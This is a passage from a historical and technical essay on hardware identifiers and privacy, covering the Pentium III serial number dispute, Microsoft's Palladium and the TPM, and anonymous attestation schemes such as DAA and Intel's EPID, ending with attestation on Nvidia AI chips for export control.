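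Intel's second reply was that its utility checked the number every 15 seconds and turned it off again if necessary. But a program could read the number between checks. If the reset came at a random moment between two checks, the number would stay readable for 7.5 seconds on average. A 500 MHz Pentium III runs 3.75 billion clock cycles in that time, and reading the number takes two CPUID instructions. According to High, the check was meant to ensure that the icon matched the state of the chip. It did that reasonably well, but it couldn't recover a number that another program had already copied.

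Pavlik (1999), in *P-III serial number security in Linux*, pointed out that a program could even switch the number off again itself, so that the utility would never detect the change. He also explained that the trick only worked if the program ran with the privileges of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux doesn't give these to ordinary programs, but on Windows 95 and 98 any program could get them by loading a driver.

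The trick would not have worked on a PC whose BIOS followed Intel's guidelines. High wrote that such a BIOS would disable the number again whenever the PC woke up. This protection also depended on the PC maker, and some makers had not agreed to include the BIOS setting.

### The Zero-Knowledge demonstration

On 10 March, less than two weeks after the chip went on sale, Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), a Montreal start-up developing privacy software, announced that its programmer Mario Contestabile had written a small ActiveX program that got round Intel's utility. The company put the working program on the web. ActiveX was Microsoft's system for running programs from web pages, and such programs had much the same access to the PC as installed software. Contestabile's program copied the serial number into a cookie while the utility's icon showed that the number was off. A browser sends a cookie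 back to the site that set it, so the number could then leave the PC with an ordinary page request.

Carey Nachenberg, chief researcher at Symantec's antivirus centre, explained the method in Computerworld's *Symantec file protects PIII privacy*. The program placed a component on the PC that acted before Intel's utility could disable the number. It also crashed the machine, presumably to make the user restart it. The program used the gap between steps 3 and 4 of Gladman's sequence, which Zero-Knowledge had now shown to exist on real PCs. The demonstration needed Windows, a browser that ran ActiveX programs and, unless the user had turned off the usual warning, a user who agreed to the download. It did not show that a website could take the number from someone who refused.

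Intel treated the program as malicious. According to InternetNews' *Zero Knowledge Systems*, Intel called Zero-Knowledge a hacker site distributing a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a harmless one, and turned to Symantec and other antivirus companies. Symantec then added the program to its virus definitions. The program did install something hidden and crash the PC, so Intel had a point. But an antivirus update that recognises one program does not stop another from exploiting the same gap, and Intel had earlier said it would try to patch any real problem.

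Zero-Knowledge also had a commercial interest in the result. It was about to sell a service that let people use the internet under pseudonyms, and one of its investors later said that the dispute had raised its profile. That is a reason to distrust its press release, which called the utility a failure, but less of a reason to distrust the result. Pentium III owners could run Zero-Knowledge's program on their own PCs, and Symantec, which was helping Intel, agreed that the program worked.

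People on the Cypherpunks mailing list, where programmers discussed cryptography and privacy, argued about who was to blame. Hahn (1999) blamed Microsoft, whose operating system let a web page's program do such things, and thought a serial number was harmless in itself. Greg Broiles replied that Intel had promised a software fix for a privacy problem in its hardware, and that software could not be trusted to provide one. Hahn conceded that Intel shouldn't make promises it couldn't keep.

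The example of Linux partly supports Hahn's side. By December 1999 recent development versions of its kernel turned the number off as the PC started, according to Samuelson (1999). The kernel did this before any ordinary program could run, which closed the gap Gladman had found. Ordinary programs also lacked the privileges for c't's trick. So software could control the number fairly well if it belonged to the operating system and ran early enough. Linux still had the feature in June 2025, when a patch by the programmer Darwish proposed a more sober name for the function responsible, then called "squash_the_stupid_serial_number".

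### Joining two customer files

All this effort to hide the number made sense only if other people could do something with it. Suppose that an online pharmacy and a discussion forum both ask visitors to accept a program that reads the number. The people and records here are invented:

| Serial number | Pharmacy's file | Forum's file |
|---|---|---|
| 0000-0672-0001-A3F5-7C20-91BE | Maria Cole, 14 Elm Road, buys insulin | "nightowl", complains about her employer |
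| 0000-0672-0000-5D11-E08B-4427 | Tom Reed, 3 Mill Lane, buys hay-fever tablets | No record |
| 0000-0673-0002-90CC-13AE-F6D4 | No record | "redkite", writes about local elections |

If the forum and the pharmacy match their files on the first column, both learn that nightowl is Maria Cole, that she probably has diabetes and that she is unhappy at work. This would have been harder with cookies alone. Redkite is still anonymous, but if a third company that has made a sale through the same PC adds its file, that will link his name to everything he has already written.

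The match could also be wrong, since nightowl may be Maria's sister, who shares her PC. But an insurer or employer who bought the joined file might not care.

### Returning a copied number

However well the owner can hide the number, a distant shop still has to accept whatever the customer's software reports, as Schneier objected. Suppose the pharmacy accepts orders on Maria's account only from her registered PC. A thief with her password and a stolen copy of the forum's file can log in from his own Pentium III and alter the pharmacy's program to send her number, as Anna's thief did at the bookshop.

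Schneier noted that a patch to the operating system could also intercept the request and supply a false answer. Intel recommended that websites' programs run CPUID directly instead of asking Windows for the number. That would have made forgery harder, but the pharmacy's program still had to run on the thief's own machine.

The check would stop a thief who had only the password, since he couldn't realistically guess 64 bits. Gladman accepted that the number could add a layer of security to online payments, though he expected the gain to be small as long as PCs themselves were insecure. But the number was never a secret, and Maria couldn't change it after a leak as she could a password. A signing key would have avoided this problem because it never leaves the chip.

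### Why a forgeable number could still track people

The serial number could be both worth worrying about and too unreliable for online commerce, because a number can be used to track ordinary customers even if it fails as a fraud check against thieves. A column in IT World Canada called this combination ironic.

Suppose a site has 100,000 visitors and 1,000 of them report false numbers. An advertiser still has the correct number for 99 per cent of the visitors, which is enough to build profiles. Now suppose 200 of the visitors are thieves with stolen passwords, and 150 of them are among the 1,000, each sending the number the site expects. The fraud check then misses three-quarters of the thieves, although only 1 per cent of visitors reported a false number.

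Schneier compared the serial number to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government had promoted in the 1990s. Officials could decode its messages with keys held in reserve. He thought that criminals would evade both systems while people who knew no better lost their privacy. He also predicted that within days of the launch, hackers would publish patches that replaced the number with a random one. Tracking would have failed too if many ordinary users had installed such patches, but that seems unlikely, given how few people change even simple settings on their PCs.

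### Whether anyone misused the number

The demonstrations showed that software could read a serial number its owner had turned off. Contemporary accounts of the two demonstrations don't describe anyone doing this to a real victim. Nachenberg said that the Zero-Knowledge program had not been "widely exploited", and he thought the threat of lawsuits would help keep it that way. In Zero-Knowledge's press release, Catlett said that malicious versions "may already have started silently circulating", but he offered no example.

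This is only moderate evidence that misuse was rare. Owners would have been unlikely to notice a program that read the number at start-up and saved it, and Symantec could detect only the programs it knew about. A better reason to think misuse was rare is that there was little to gain from it. Hardly any websites or software companies used the number, so a stolen one would have given access to few accounts and matched few records. If shops and advertisers had adopted it widely, both the gap at start-up and the ease of forgery would have been worth exploiting.

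## The dispute over Palladium and the Trusted Platform Module, 2002 to 2007

When Intel dropped the serial number, its British spokesman pointed to an industry group working on something better. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999 (Markoff, 2002, *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced*). The alliance published its first specification in 2000, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. That changed in June 2002, when Microsoft announced Palladium, which would use a security chip to let outsiders check what software a PC was running. By 2005 Microsoft had postponed most of the plan. Critics had attacked it fiercely, but the cost of rewriting applications for it was probably the bigger reason.

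### The alliance and its chip

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, thought the serial number and the new chip belonged to the same programme. Anderson (2003) wrote in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that Intel had been planning since the mid-1990s to build functions like the chip's into its processors, with the serial number as a first step. He thought the public reaction made Intel pause and "seek safety in numbers" by setting up a consortium. The consortium formed nine months after Intel announced the serial number, which fits his account, but he cited no evidence of what Intel intended.

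IBM had a simpler reason to join. It was already selling PCs with its own security chip, essentially a smartcard fixed to the motherboard, which saved customers the cost of separate cards and readers. Other companies were building similar products and wanted a common standard. This account comes from *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), a reply to the critics by an IBM researcher who said that his views were not necessarily his employer's. If he was right, a similar alliance would probably have formed without the 1999 protests.

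In April 2003 the Trusted Computing Group replaced the alliance and took over its specifications. Palladium was a separate and much larger project. It began in about 1998 with a few Microsoft employees who were trying to protect online films from copying, according to an interview with their manager, John Manferdelli (Microsoft, 2002). They came to think the same design could protect many other things.

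### The four functions

Palladium would have run a small second operating system, the "nexus", beside Windows. Windows and existing programs would work as before, while programs that needed protection would run their sensitive parts under the nexus, which would offer them four functions.

The first was isolated memory. Ordinarily, a virus that takes over Windows can read what other programs hold in memory, such as a bank password. Palladium's hardware would have prevented this by keeping part of the memory unreadable even to Windows. With protected input and output, the keyboard would have encrypted each keystroke so that only the intended program could decrypt it, and other software would have been unable to capture what that program displayed on the screen.

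Sealed storage encrypted a file so that only a particular program on a particular PC could open it. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen 2003), a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, used the example of a private diary. The SirCam worm had been emailing people's documents to strangers. If it had sent a sealed diary, no computer except the owner's could have read the file, and the worm itself couldn't have opened it on the owner's PC.

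The fourth function was attestation, which would show another computer which software was running, but not whether that software was safe. In an interview published by Microsoft (2003), Windows architect Bryan Willman compared it to a notary confirming who signed a document without judging its quality.

Sealed storage and attestation both need a reliable way to identify software. The PC uses a hash, a short number calculated from a program's code that changes if anyone alters even one character. In the alliance's design, each piece of software that loads during start-up first hashes the next piece and sends the result to the TPM. The chip combines it with the value it already holds in a small store called a platform configuration register:

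new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

The final value therefore depends on every piece and on the order in which they loaded. To seal a key, the TPM records the required register value and later releases the key only if the register matches it. To attest, it signs the register's value together with a random challenge from the outsider. Palladium would have applied the same idea to the nexus and its programs rather than to everything the PC had loaded since startup.

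### Whether the chip decided what could run

Anderson called the TPM the "Fritz chip", after Senator Fritz Hollings, who wanted a law to require copy protection in consumer electronics. In *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, an earlier version of his FAQ, Anderson claimed that the chip "takes charge" when the PC starts. According to him, it would check the hardware against an approved list and the operating system against a list of revoked serial numbers.

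Safford tested his claims on a PC with the chip. He replied that the chip executes nothing and only answers requests, so it cannot stop a program from running. The specifications contained no approved list or revocation list. Safford accused Anderson and other critics of presenting speculation as fact. In his August 2003 version, Anderson conceded the main point by describing the chip as a "passive monitoring component". He still wrote that software would check components against an approved list, but he now assigned this job to the nexus.

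Microsoft (2003) also denied that, in a technical FAQ issued that July. It said the nexus took no part in starting Windows, so it couldn't block an operating system or an ordinary program. It also said anyone could write a program for the nexus without Microsoft's approval. Schoen, a critic of the project, agreed that neither design would prevent people from running the software of their choice.

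The early critics were wrong about how control would work. Anderson replied that control had moved from the chip to the applications. In *Cryptography and Competition Policy*, he quoted Microsoft's admission that an application could use Palladium to enforce a policy agreed between a user and a provider, including rules about other software. Disney, for instance, could refuse to send a film to any player it hadn't approved. The viewer would formally have agreed to this, but only because there was no other way to get the film.

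### Lock-in and deletion at a distance

Anderson's competition paper was more about office documents than films. He started from a theory in software economics that a company's customers are worth roughly what it would cost them to switch to a competitor. If they were worth more, a competitor could pay them to move, and if they were worth less, the company could raise its prices. By this theory, doubling the cost of leaving Microsoft Office should roughly double the value of Microsoft's software business.

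He gave the example of a law firm that wants to replace Office. Without trusted computing, it must retrain its staff, install the new software and convert its files. If clients have sent it documents sealed to Office, it also needs their permission to move those files. Suppose it has 1,000 clients and each is 99 per cent likely to agree. If they decide independently, the chance that all agree is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. The firm would almost certainly have to keep Office for some of its files.

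Palladium's design would have allowed this, since sealed storage let a program restrict a file to itself and other software it trusted. Microsoft pointed out that users could move protected data to a new PC, but that wouldn't have helped someone who wanted to switch to a competitor's program. The argument is weaker in assuming that clients would seal so many documents. Anderson himself wrote that governments had found similar controls poor value because they prevented more good things than bad. He expected companies to adopt only the simpler uses, such as internal emails that become unreadable after 90 days. If he was right, the typical law firm would have had few sealed documents and could have stopped using Office fairly easily.

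He also warned, more dramatically, about censorship. A court or government might order a software company to make its programs delete a banned document wherever it was stored, and he imagined a secret police force wiping everything a dissident had ever written. Microsoft answered that Palladium had no mechanism for deleting files or searching for illegal ones. This was true of Palladium itself, but the answer didn't cover applications. As Schoen explained, a programmer could write a word processor that regularly downloaded a list of banned documents and refused to open them. The owner of an ordinary PC could alter or trick that program, but with attestation and sealed storage, the altered program would no longer get the keys to the owner's files.

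So the threat was technically possible, but a software company would have had to build the feature, either willingly or under a court order. Such a feature was also possible without Palladium. In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its customers' Kindles, which it could do because it controlled their software. Palladium would have brought that kind of control to the PC, where owners were used to changing their software.

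### Copy protection

Microsoft insisted that Palladium was not digital rights management (DRM), technology that enforces a publisher's rules on the user's own machine. *MS white paper says Palladium open, clean, not DRM* (Lettice, 2002) reported that a leaked white paper made the same claim. Manferdelli said that neither technology would require the other. But he also said that Palladium would give DRM "a more trusted base", and the project had started as a way to protect films. Anderson quoted a senior Microsoft manager who, when asked whether the company meant to fight piracy, said that "helping people to run stolen software just isn't our aim in life".

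Safford defended only the chip. He thought DRM was "stupid" but said that condemning the chip for supporting it was like banning encryption because terrorists use it. The comparison works for protected keys and sealed files, which serve whoever uses them, but less well for attestation. Disney can refuse to sell to customers who won't prove what software they run, while an ordinary customer can hardly make Disney do the same.

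His engineering argument was better. DRM has to resist the PC's owner, but the alliance had designed the chip to resist remote attackers and had excluded physical attacks by the owner from its security goals. Microsoft likewise said that Palladium would not stop hardware attacks by someone in control of the machine. One skilled owner who extracts a film can share it with everyone, so this weakness is serious for copy protection. It matters much less for lock-in, because a law firm won't attack the chips in its own PCs to get out of an Office licence.

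### From being recognised to being refused

Some critics saw Palladium as a repeat of the serial number. EPIC, which had helped organise the 1999 boycott, obtained government documents on the project under the Freedom of Information Act. According to EPIC's *Microsoft Palladium*, the documents described "unique machine identifiers", which EPIC said raised privacy problems similar to the serial number's. InternetNews' *Is Microsoft’s Palladium a Trojan Horse?* reported that Jason Catlett of Junkbusters, another organiser of the boycott, objected to Microsoft being in charge of so much personal information.

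Microsoft responded to the comparison in its FAQ, writing that any program could read the Pentium III's number, whereas Palladium would reveal no identity without the user's permission. Palladium's security chip did have a unique key, but the PC would normally use temporary keys certified by outside companies. Those companies could still have linked the temporary keys to the PC, and cryptographers were looking for ways to prevent this. Safford added that owners could switch off access to the endorsement key and that IBM had never recorded any of these keys, because no customer had asked it to. Without those records, outsiders could not yet verify that the chips in IBM's PCs were genuine.

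Schoen's main objection would hold even if nobody could tell one PC from another. Suppose a bank's website receives no information about Anna's computer except the hash of her browser. If the hash isn't on the bank's approved list, the site can turn her away, even if the bank doesn't know who she is or whether she has visited before.

Websites had already tried to control which browser people used. Microsoft's MSN site briefly blocked competitors' browsers, and some banks claimed to require Internet Explorer. Users got round both restrictions by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. The sites could not verify this identification, just as shops could not verify the serial number they received. Attestation would have removed this weakness. Schoen thought people usually benefit when outsiders can't tell what software they run, because nobody can force them to use a program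 without being able to check.

Schoen gave the example of Samba, free software that lets a computer stand in for a Windows file server. Its programmers had worked out Microsoft's protocol by studying how Windows computers communicated. If Windows demanded an attestation from every server, Samba could copy the protocol perfectly and still fail, because it couldn't sign a statement that it was Microsoft's program. Schoen argued that any company with enough market power would be able to shut out rival software this way, though he did not claim that Microsoft planned to.

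Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, made the same complaint in more general terms. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman (2002) asked, "Who should your computer take its orders from?" and accused film, music and computer companies of planning to make PCs obey them instead of their owners. He preferred the name "treacherous computing" because he thought the plan would make a computer "systematically disobey you".

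Taken literally, this was wrong, since an owner could still run any program and change any setting. But it describes fairly well what would have happened to free software, Stallman's own remedy. People have the right to change free software, but a changed program has a different hash, so a website that accepted only approved hashes would reject it, however harmless the change. Anderson thought this would discourage volunteers from writing free software. Safford replied that nobody certified code for the chip and that IBM was preparing free Linux software for it. IBM did release that software, so free software could use the chip, but a bank or music shop could still refuse to accept a home-made version of Linux.

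Microsoft answered most of these fears by saying that Palladium was optional, as Intel had said of the serial number. Anderson replied that if people switched it off, the chip would withhold the keys to their files and bank accounts. He predicted that by 2008 the consequences of switching it off might be "simply intolerable". EPIC's David Banisar had argued much the same about the serial number, but the argument was stronger against Palladium because users could not fake an attestation. Anderson's forecast was never properly tested, because Microsoft didn't ship the product he described.

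### Schoen's owner override

Schoen accepted isolated memory, protected input and output, and sealed storage, and he wanted to repair attestation rather than remove it. Under his "owner override", a person physically present at the PC could order the chip to sign a false statement about the PC's software. Ordinarily the chip signs a hash of the software that is actually running, and a website refuses service unless that hash is on its list of accepted hashes. With the override, the owner can make the chip sign any other value, including a hash from the website's list.

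A virus couldn't use the override, because that would require someone at the keyboard with the owner's credentials. If a virus altered Anna's banking program, the chip would still report the change and the bank could refuse to send her data. If Anna had replaced the program herself, she could report the one the bank expected, so the bank couldn't penalize her for the change. In an office, the employer would own the PCs and hold the credentials, so staff couldn't use the override to get round company rules.

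Schoen acknowledged that the override would prevent some uses of attestation. Games companies couldn't use it to catch cheats, film companies couldn't use it to enforce their rules, and a research project that borrowed strangers' PCs couldn't use it to make sure the owners hadn't faked the results. Each of these uses guards against the computer's owner, and the override lets the owner defeat any such check, whether its purpose is selfish or legitimate.

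Another danger, which he didn't discuss, is that a fraudster who can persuade people to type in their passwords could probably persuade some of them to use the override. The override would also have protected owners only if nearly every PC had it. If some PCs came without it and the chip's certificate showed which ones, a film company could sell only to their owners. The Trusted Computing Group never put the override into its specification, and companies that wanted to check on customers remotely had good reason to prefer a chip without it.

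### From the new name to disk encryption

Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base on 25 January 2003. Bad publicity seems to have been part of the reason, judging by the headline of a Register story that Anderson cited. In May 2003 Microsoft showed the nexus running at WinHEC, its annual conference for hardware engineers, and promised a test version for the following year.

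By then there were also doubts that had little to do with civil liberties. *Microsoft to Get More Control of the PC?* (Fisher, 2003) reported that security experts and potential customers thought the design might be more useful to Microsoft and its partners than to users. After studying the plans, eWeek's laboratory saw "significant implementation hurdles", because Microsoft was in effect building a second operating system inside Windows. In March 2004, an analyst's report, *Appendix A, Next-Generation Secure Computing Base* (Cherry, 2004), warned that customer demand was uncertain.

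Microsoft retreated at the next WinHEC, in May 2004, in a confusing way. Rooney (2004) reported for the trade magazine CRN that Microsoft had killed the project and that its executives had confirmed this. Microsoft spent much of the following day denying it. "NGSCB is alive and kicking," product manager Mario Juarez said, according to eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004). He described a redesign. According to the news report *WinHEC*, the original plan protected small amounts of data in specially written parts of programs, and Microsoft now wanted to protect more data without making anyone rewrite their applications. At the end of May, Cherry (2004) noted in *NGSCB* that the company had never fully developed the old design and had revealed little about the new one.

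Microsoft promised details by the end of 2004 but did not provide them by then. In 2005 it confirmed that only a "sliver" of the plan would appear in the next version of Windows, IT World Canada reported. That version, Windows Vista, went on sale to businesses in November 2006 and to the public in January 2007. The part it included was BitLocker, which encrypts a whole disk and came only with the more expensive editions.

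BitLocker can seal the disk's key to the register values that the TPM recorded during a normal start. A thief who moves the disk to another PC doesn't have that TPM. If the thief starts the stolen PC with different software, the register values differ and the TPM does not release the key. An owner who changes the PC can still unlock the disk with a recovery password. BitLocker therefore used the chip as Safford had described, to protect the owner's data from other people, and it did not report to any website.

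### Why Microsoft retreated

Microsoft blamed the cost of rewriting software, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB* and BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005) repeated this explanation. It suited the company, which would rather say that customers wanted compatibility than that they distrusted Microsoft. But it is plausible, because a software company would have had to split its program in two and maintain both halves. Its customers would also have needed a new processor, chipset, graphics hardware and keyboard. Few companies would write such programs until people had the hardware, which few people would buy without programs to run on it.

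Microsoft also had more urgent problems. According to Rooney, it had spent a year dealing with Windows' security failures and had shifted its attention to a simpler protection that new AMD and Intel processors supported. In August 2004 it cut WinFS, a new file storage system, from the same version of Windows. Nobody had organised a campaign against WinFS, so Microsoft was evidently willing to drop ambitious features for ordinary engineering reasons.

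The best evidence is in what Microsoft kept:

| Function | Schoen's view | In Windows Vista |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated memory | Useful | Dropped |
| Protected input and output | Useful | Dropped as a general feature |
| Sealed storage | Useful, but can worsen lock-in | Kept for disk encryption |
| Attestation | Harmful without an owner override | Windows made no use of it |

Microsoft dropped attestation, which its critics opposed, but it also dropped isolated memory, which even Schoen wanted. This suggests that it wasn't mainly responding to its critics. It kept disk encryption, the one use that worked without changes to applications. Vista also included a separate protected path for films, which was the kind of copy protection critics had feared but didn't need a TPM.

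The protest still had some effect. It probably contributed to the change of name, and Anderson credited the outcry with making Microsoft rule out blacklists of pirated software in Palladium. It may also have made software companies less willing to invest in a platform that their customers had learned to distrust. If so, part of the "engineering" cause was a result of the protest, though no published evidence shows how large a part. PC makers went on installing the chip, with its endorsement key inside, despite the campaign.

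## Cryptographic designs that prove a chip is genuine without naming it

The endorsement key that PC makers kept installing had the same linking problem as any other signing key. If Maria Cole's PC used it to answer every website's challenge, the online pharmacy and the discussion forum would both receive the same public key and could use it to link their records about her.

Putting the same private key in every TPM would make all signatures look alike, but *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) pointed out that this would never work in practice. Once someone extracted the key from a single chip and published it, a verifier (whoever checks the chip's answer) could no longer tell real TPMs from imitations. A usable design has to hide which chip signed and still let verifiers reject a chip whose key has leaked. The industry first tried to do this with a trusted go-between.

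### The privacy certificate authority

The go-between was a "privacy certificate authority", a company that would vouch for TPMs without naming them. As Camenisch describes it, the procedure had four steps:

1. The TPM creates a fresh key pair, the attestation identity key.
2. It sends the new public key to the authority and uses its endorsement key to prove that the request comes from a real TPM.
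3. The authority looks for the endorsement key in its list of valid TPMs and, if it is there, signs a certificate for the new key.
4. The TPM signs the website's challenge with the new key and sends the certificate along.

The pharmacy receives a key that is new to it and the authority's certification that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. If Maria's PC gets a different key for the forum, the two sites have no shared identifier from the chip that they could use to link her visits.

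The authority, however, learns which TPM asked for which keys. It doesn't need to know where Maria will use them. If the pharmacy and the forum each send it the key they saw, it can look up both and find the same endorsement key behind them. Even if everyone at the authority is honest, a leak or a court order that exposed its records would allow the keys to be linked in the same way.

The authority was also awkward to run. It had to take part in every transaction that needed a new key, so it had to be constantly online yet as secure as a certificate authority that normally works offline. And it had to know the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs, but IBM, for one, had kept no record of the keys in its own PCs.

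### Joining and signing under direct anonymous attestation

In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen, cryptographers at Intel, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, published direct anonymous attestation. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM specification. A chip communicates with an authority, now called the issuer, when it joins the scheme. The issuer takes no part when the chip signs and can't recognise the chip's signatures, even if it pools its records with a website's.

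The scheme depends on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that you know a secret without telling them anything else about it. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose everyone knows that 3<sup>f</sup> leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23, and only Maria's chip knows that f = 7. The chip can prove to the pharmacy that it knows f:

1. The chip picks a random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 3<sup>4</sup>, which is 12.
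2. The pharmacy replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The chip calculates 4 − 3 × 7 = −17. The remainders of powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here, so −17 is equivalent to 5, and the chip sends 5.
4. The pharmacy checks that 3<sup>5</sup> × 2<sup>3</sup> leaves 12, which it does.

The answer 5 reveals nothing about 7, because the pharmacy doesn't know the random 4 that the chip mixed in. A cheat who guessed the challenge in advance could prepare a convincing first message, so real systems choose challenges from a range too large to guess from. They can also calculate the challenge with a hash function, which turns the proof into a signature.

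To join, the chip needs a certificate on a secret that the issuer never sees. The issuer publishes four large numbers, n, R, S and Z, and keeps the two prime factors of n to itself. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by n. Leaving out some detail (the real scheme splits f in two to save computing time), joining works like this:

1. The chip chooses a secret f and a random j, and sends U = R<sup>f</sup> · S<sup>j</sup>. The random part hides f.
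2. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows f and j. The issuer then encrypts a random number to the chip's endorsement key, and the chip shows that it could decrypt it by returning a hash of that number and U.
3. The issuer chooses a prime e and a random k, and sends them back with A = (Z ÷ (U · S<sup>k</sup>))<sup>1/e</sup>.

With v = j + k, Maria's PC now has numbers that satisfy

A<sup>e</sup> · R<sup>f</sup> · S<sup>v</sup> = Z (mod n)

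The issuer can take the e-th root in step 3 because it knows the factors of n. Cryptographers believe that nobody else can, so anyone who knows numbers that fit the equation must have got them from the issuer.

The issuer would recognise A, so when the PC signs, it picks a random w and sends A′ = A · S<sup>−w</sup> instead. The same equation holds for A′ if v + ew replaces v, and the PC proves in zero knowledge that it knows the remaining numbers. Since w is new each time, A′ looks random both to the issuer and to a website that has seen the chip before.

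### One tag for the pharmacy, another for the forum

Each signature also contains a tag:

T = b<sup>f</sup> (mod p)

Here p is a large public prime and b is a number called the base. The chip's side can pick b at random for each signature, in which case the tags never repeat. Alternatively, the PC derives b from the name of the website, and then the same chip always gives that site the same tag. Using 23 for p again, and supposing that the pharmacy's base is 3 and the forum's is 4:

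| Chip | Tag at the pharmacy | Tag at the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's (f = 7) | 2 | 8 |
| Tom's (f = 5) | 13 | 12 |

The pharmacy gets a 2 whenever Maria's PC returns, so it can recognise the PC. The forum gets an 8. With such small numbers, the two sites could try every possible f and discover that the 2 and the 8 came from the same PC. Camenisch suggests about 208 bits for f and 1,632 bits for p, which rules out such a search.

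This keeps the sites from matching Maria's chip, but the pharmacy still has her name and address, and if she gave the forum the same email address, the sites can match that. The verifier chooses between a random base and a named one, and if she objects she can only go elsewhere, as with the serial number. Two companies could even agree on a shared name, which would make their tags for her chip identical. Camenisch left such choices to policy. He noted that changing names more or less often, say once per verifier per day, could give anything from full identification to full anonymity.

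### Shutting out a stolen key

If someone extracts f from a chip and the value becomes public, verifiers add it to a blacklist. For each signature, they raise the base to every f on the list and compare the results with the tag. If a pharmacy learned that f = 7 had leaked, it would calculate 3<sup>7</sup>, get 2 and refuse Maria's chip and every imitation of it. The check also works with random bases.

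A careful thief might keep f secret and sell a thousand imitation chips containing it, which would leave verifiers with nothing to put on the list. A site with a fixed base would still notice a thousand customers with the same tag. Random bases are more private, but they make cloned chips harder to find because the site would no longer see matching tags.

Camenisch proposed a way round this. The PC sends its fixed tag to a separate checker, which counts how often that tag has appeared and, if it finds no problem, issues a single-use credential. The PC then uses the credential at the pharmacy with a random base. The checker can count Maria's visits but doesn't see what she buys, and the pharmacy can't link her purchases.

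### What the proofs leave out

The security argument depends on two problems being hard and treats the hash function's output as random. Nobody can forge a certificate if the strong RSA assumption, which concerns those e-th roots, holds, and the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption implies that nobody can tell when two tags with different bases share an exponent. Both assumptions are standard, and they are a firmer basis for trust than a company's promise to keep its records private.

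But the proof of anonymity applies only if the software on Maria's PC follows the protocol. The TPM is slow, so the designers gave much of the calculation to the PC, whose software could attach an identifier to every message. They accepted this risk because the PC controls the TPM's communications anyway. The guarantee would therefore not cover a hidden program like the one Zero-Knowledge Systems used to read serial numbers in 1999.

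Smyth, Ryan and Chen, in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, showed that corrupt administrators could break the scheme's privacy by exploiting the large share of the work that the PC does. The formulas imply that careless use of bases could have a similar result. When a chip joins, it also gives the issuer a tag calculated with the issuer's own base. If a website used the same base, its tag for Maria would match the one the issuer had filed beside her endorsement key.

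### Enhanced Privacy ID and Intel's return to ordinary signatures

Intel's own variant addressed the case of a thief who extracts a chip's key and keeps it secret. In *Enhanced Privacy ID*, Brickell and Li (2007) observed that the original scheme could not revoke such a key without giving up full unlinkability, and that privacy advocates "were not fond of" named bases. Later discovering which chip the thief had opened would not help the issuer revoke the key, because the issuer had never known the chip's secret.

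Their solution was to revoke a chip by one of its signatures. Suppose a suspicious signature has base 3 and tag 2. A revocation manager puts this pair on a list, and from then on every chip must prove in zero knowledge that its own f does not turn 3 into 2. Tom's chip can do this, because its f turns 3 into 13. The chip that made the suspicious signature can't, so verifiers reject it without learning which chip it is. This takes extra work, since a chip has to give a proof for every entry on the list.

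Brickell and Li chose not to let the manager open a signature and see who made it, because the manager could then trace people without their knowledge. With Enhanced Privacy ID, a user who isn't on the list knows that nobody can trace him. They suggested the scheme for driving licences, so that a restaurant could confirm a customer's age on two consecutive nights without being able to tell that it had seen the same licence twice.

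Intel built Enhanced Privacy ID into its chipsets from 2008 and its processors from 2011. In 2016 it reported at the RSA conference, where it had presented the serial number 17 years before, that it had shipped over 2.4 billion keys. *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security*, an Intel white paper for makers of connected devices, put the figure at more than 2.5 billion by that September. These are Intel's own counts of the keys it made, and they don't show how many were used, or used anonymously. Intel listed DRM among the applications, so one use of the technology was to let a film company check a PC without identifying it.

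The white paper also told companies that the privacy features were optional and that a provider could track a particular device if both sides agreed. Intel favoured linkable signatures in its own attestation service for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which lets a program run in memory that the operating system can't read. Customers could choose random or named bases, but Intel described named bases as "preferred to protect against compromise", presumably because they help detect cloned keys.

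Intel has since abandoned anonymous signatures for SGX on servers. According to a support article that Intel last reviewed in October 2022, its newest Xeon Scalable processors no longer supported Enhanced Privacy ID, and future ones wouldn't either. Data-centre customers had moved to attestation with ECDSA, an ordinary signature scheme with one public key for each private key, because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel. Intel closed the older attestation service on 2 April 2025. ECDSA is now the only kind of remote attestation that SGX supports, according to Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*, which lists "Prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted" among the uses of attestation.

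Intel's explanation is plausible. A company that owns ten thousand servers wants to know which one it is communicating with, and gains nothing from their anonymity. Cryptographers had designed the scheme for private individuals, but the customers here were companies that ran servers. This is probably the closest precedent for AI chips, which are also mostly owned by companies and kept in data centers.

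### Why an export authority wants the chip's name

Nvidia's AI chips identify themselves much as a TPM would without a privacy authority. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's protected computing mode, each chip has its own identity key fused into the hardware and a matching certificate. The identity key certifies a second key, which signs the chip's reports. A verifier checks both certificates, so it always learns which chip sent the report.

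Nvidia could in principle use anonymous signatures instead, but they would be of little use for export control. A data centre in Malaysia could buy 1,000 restricted chips and secretly send 400 of them to China. If the chips sign with random bases, the remaining 600 could still give genuine answers to 1,000 challenges.

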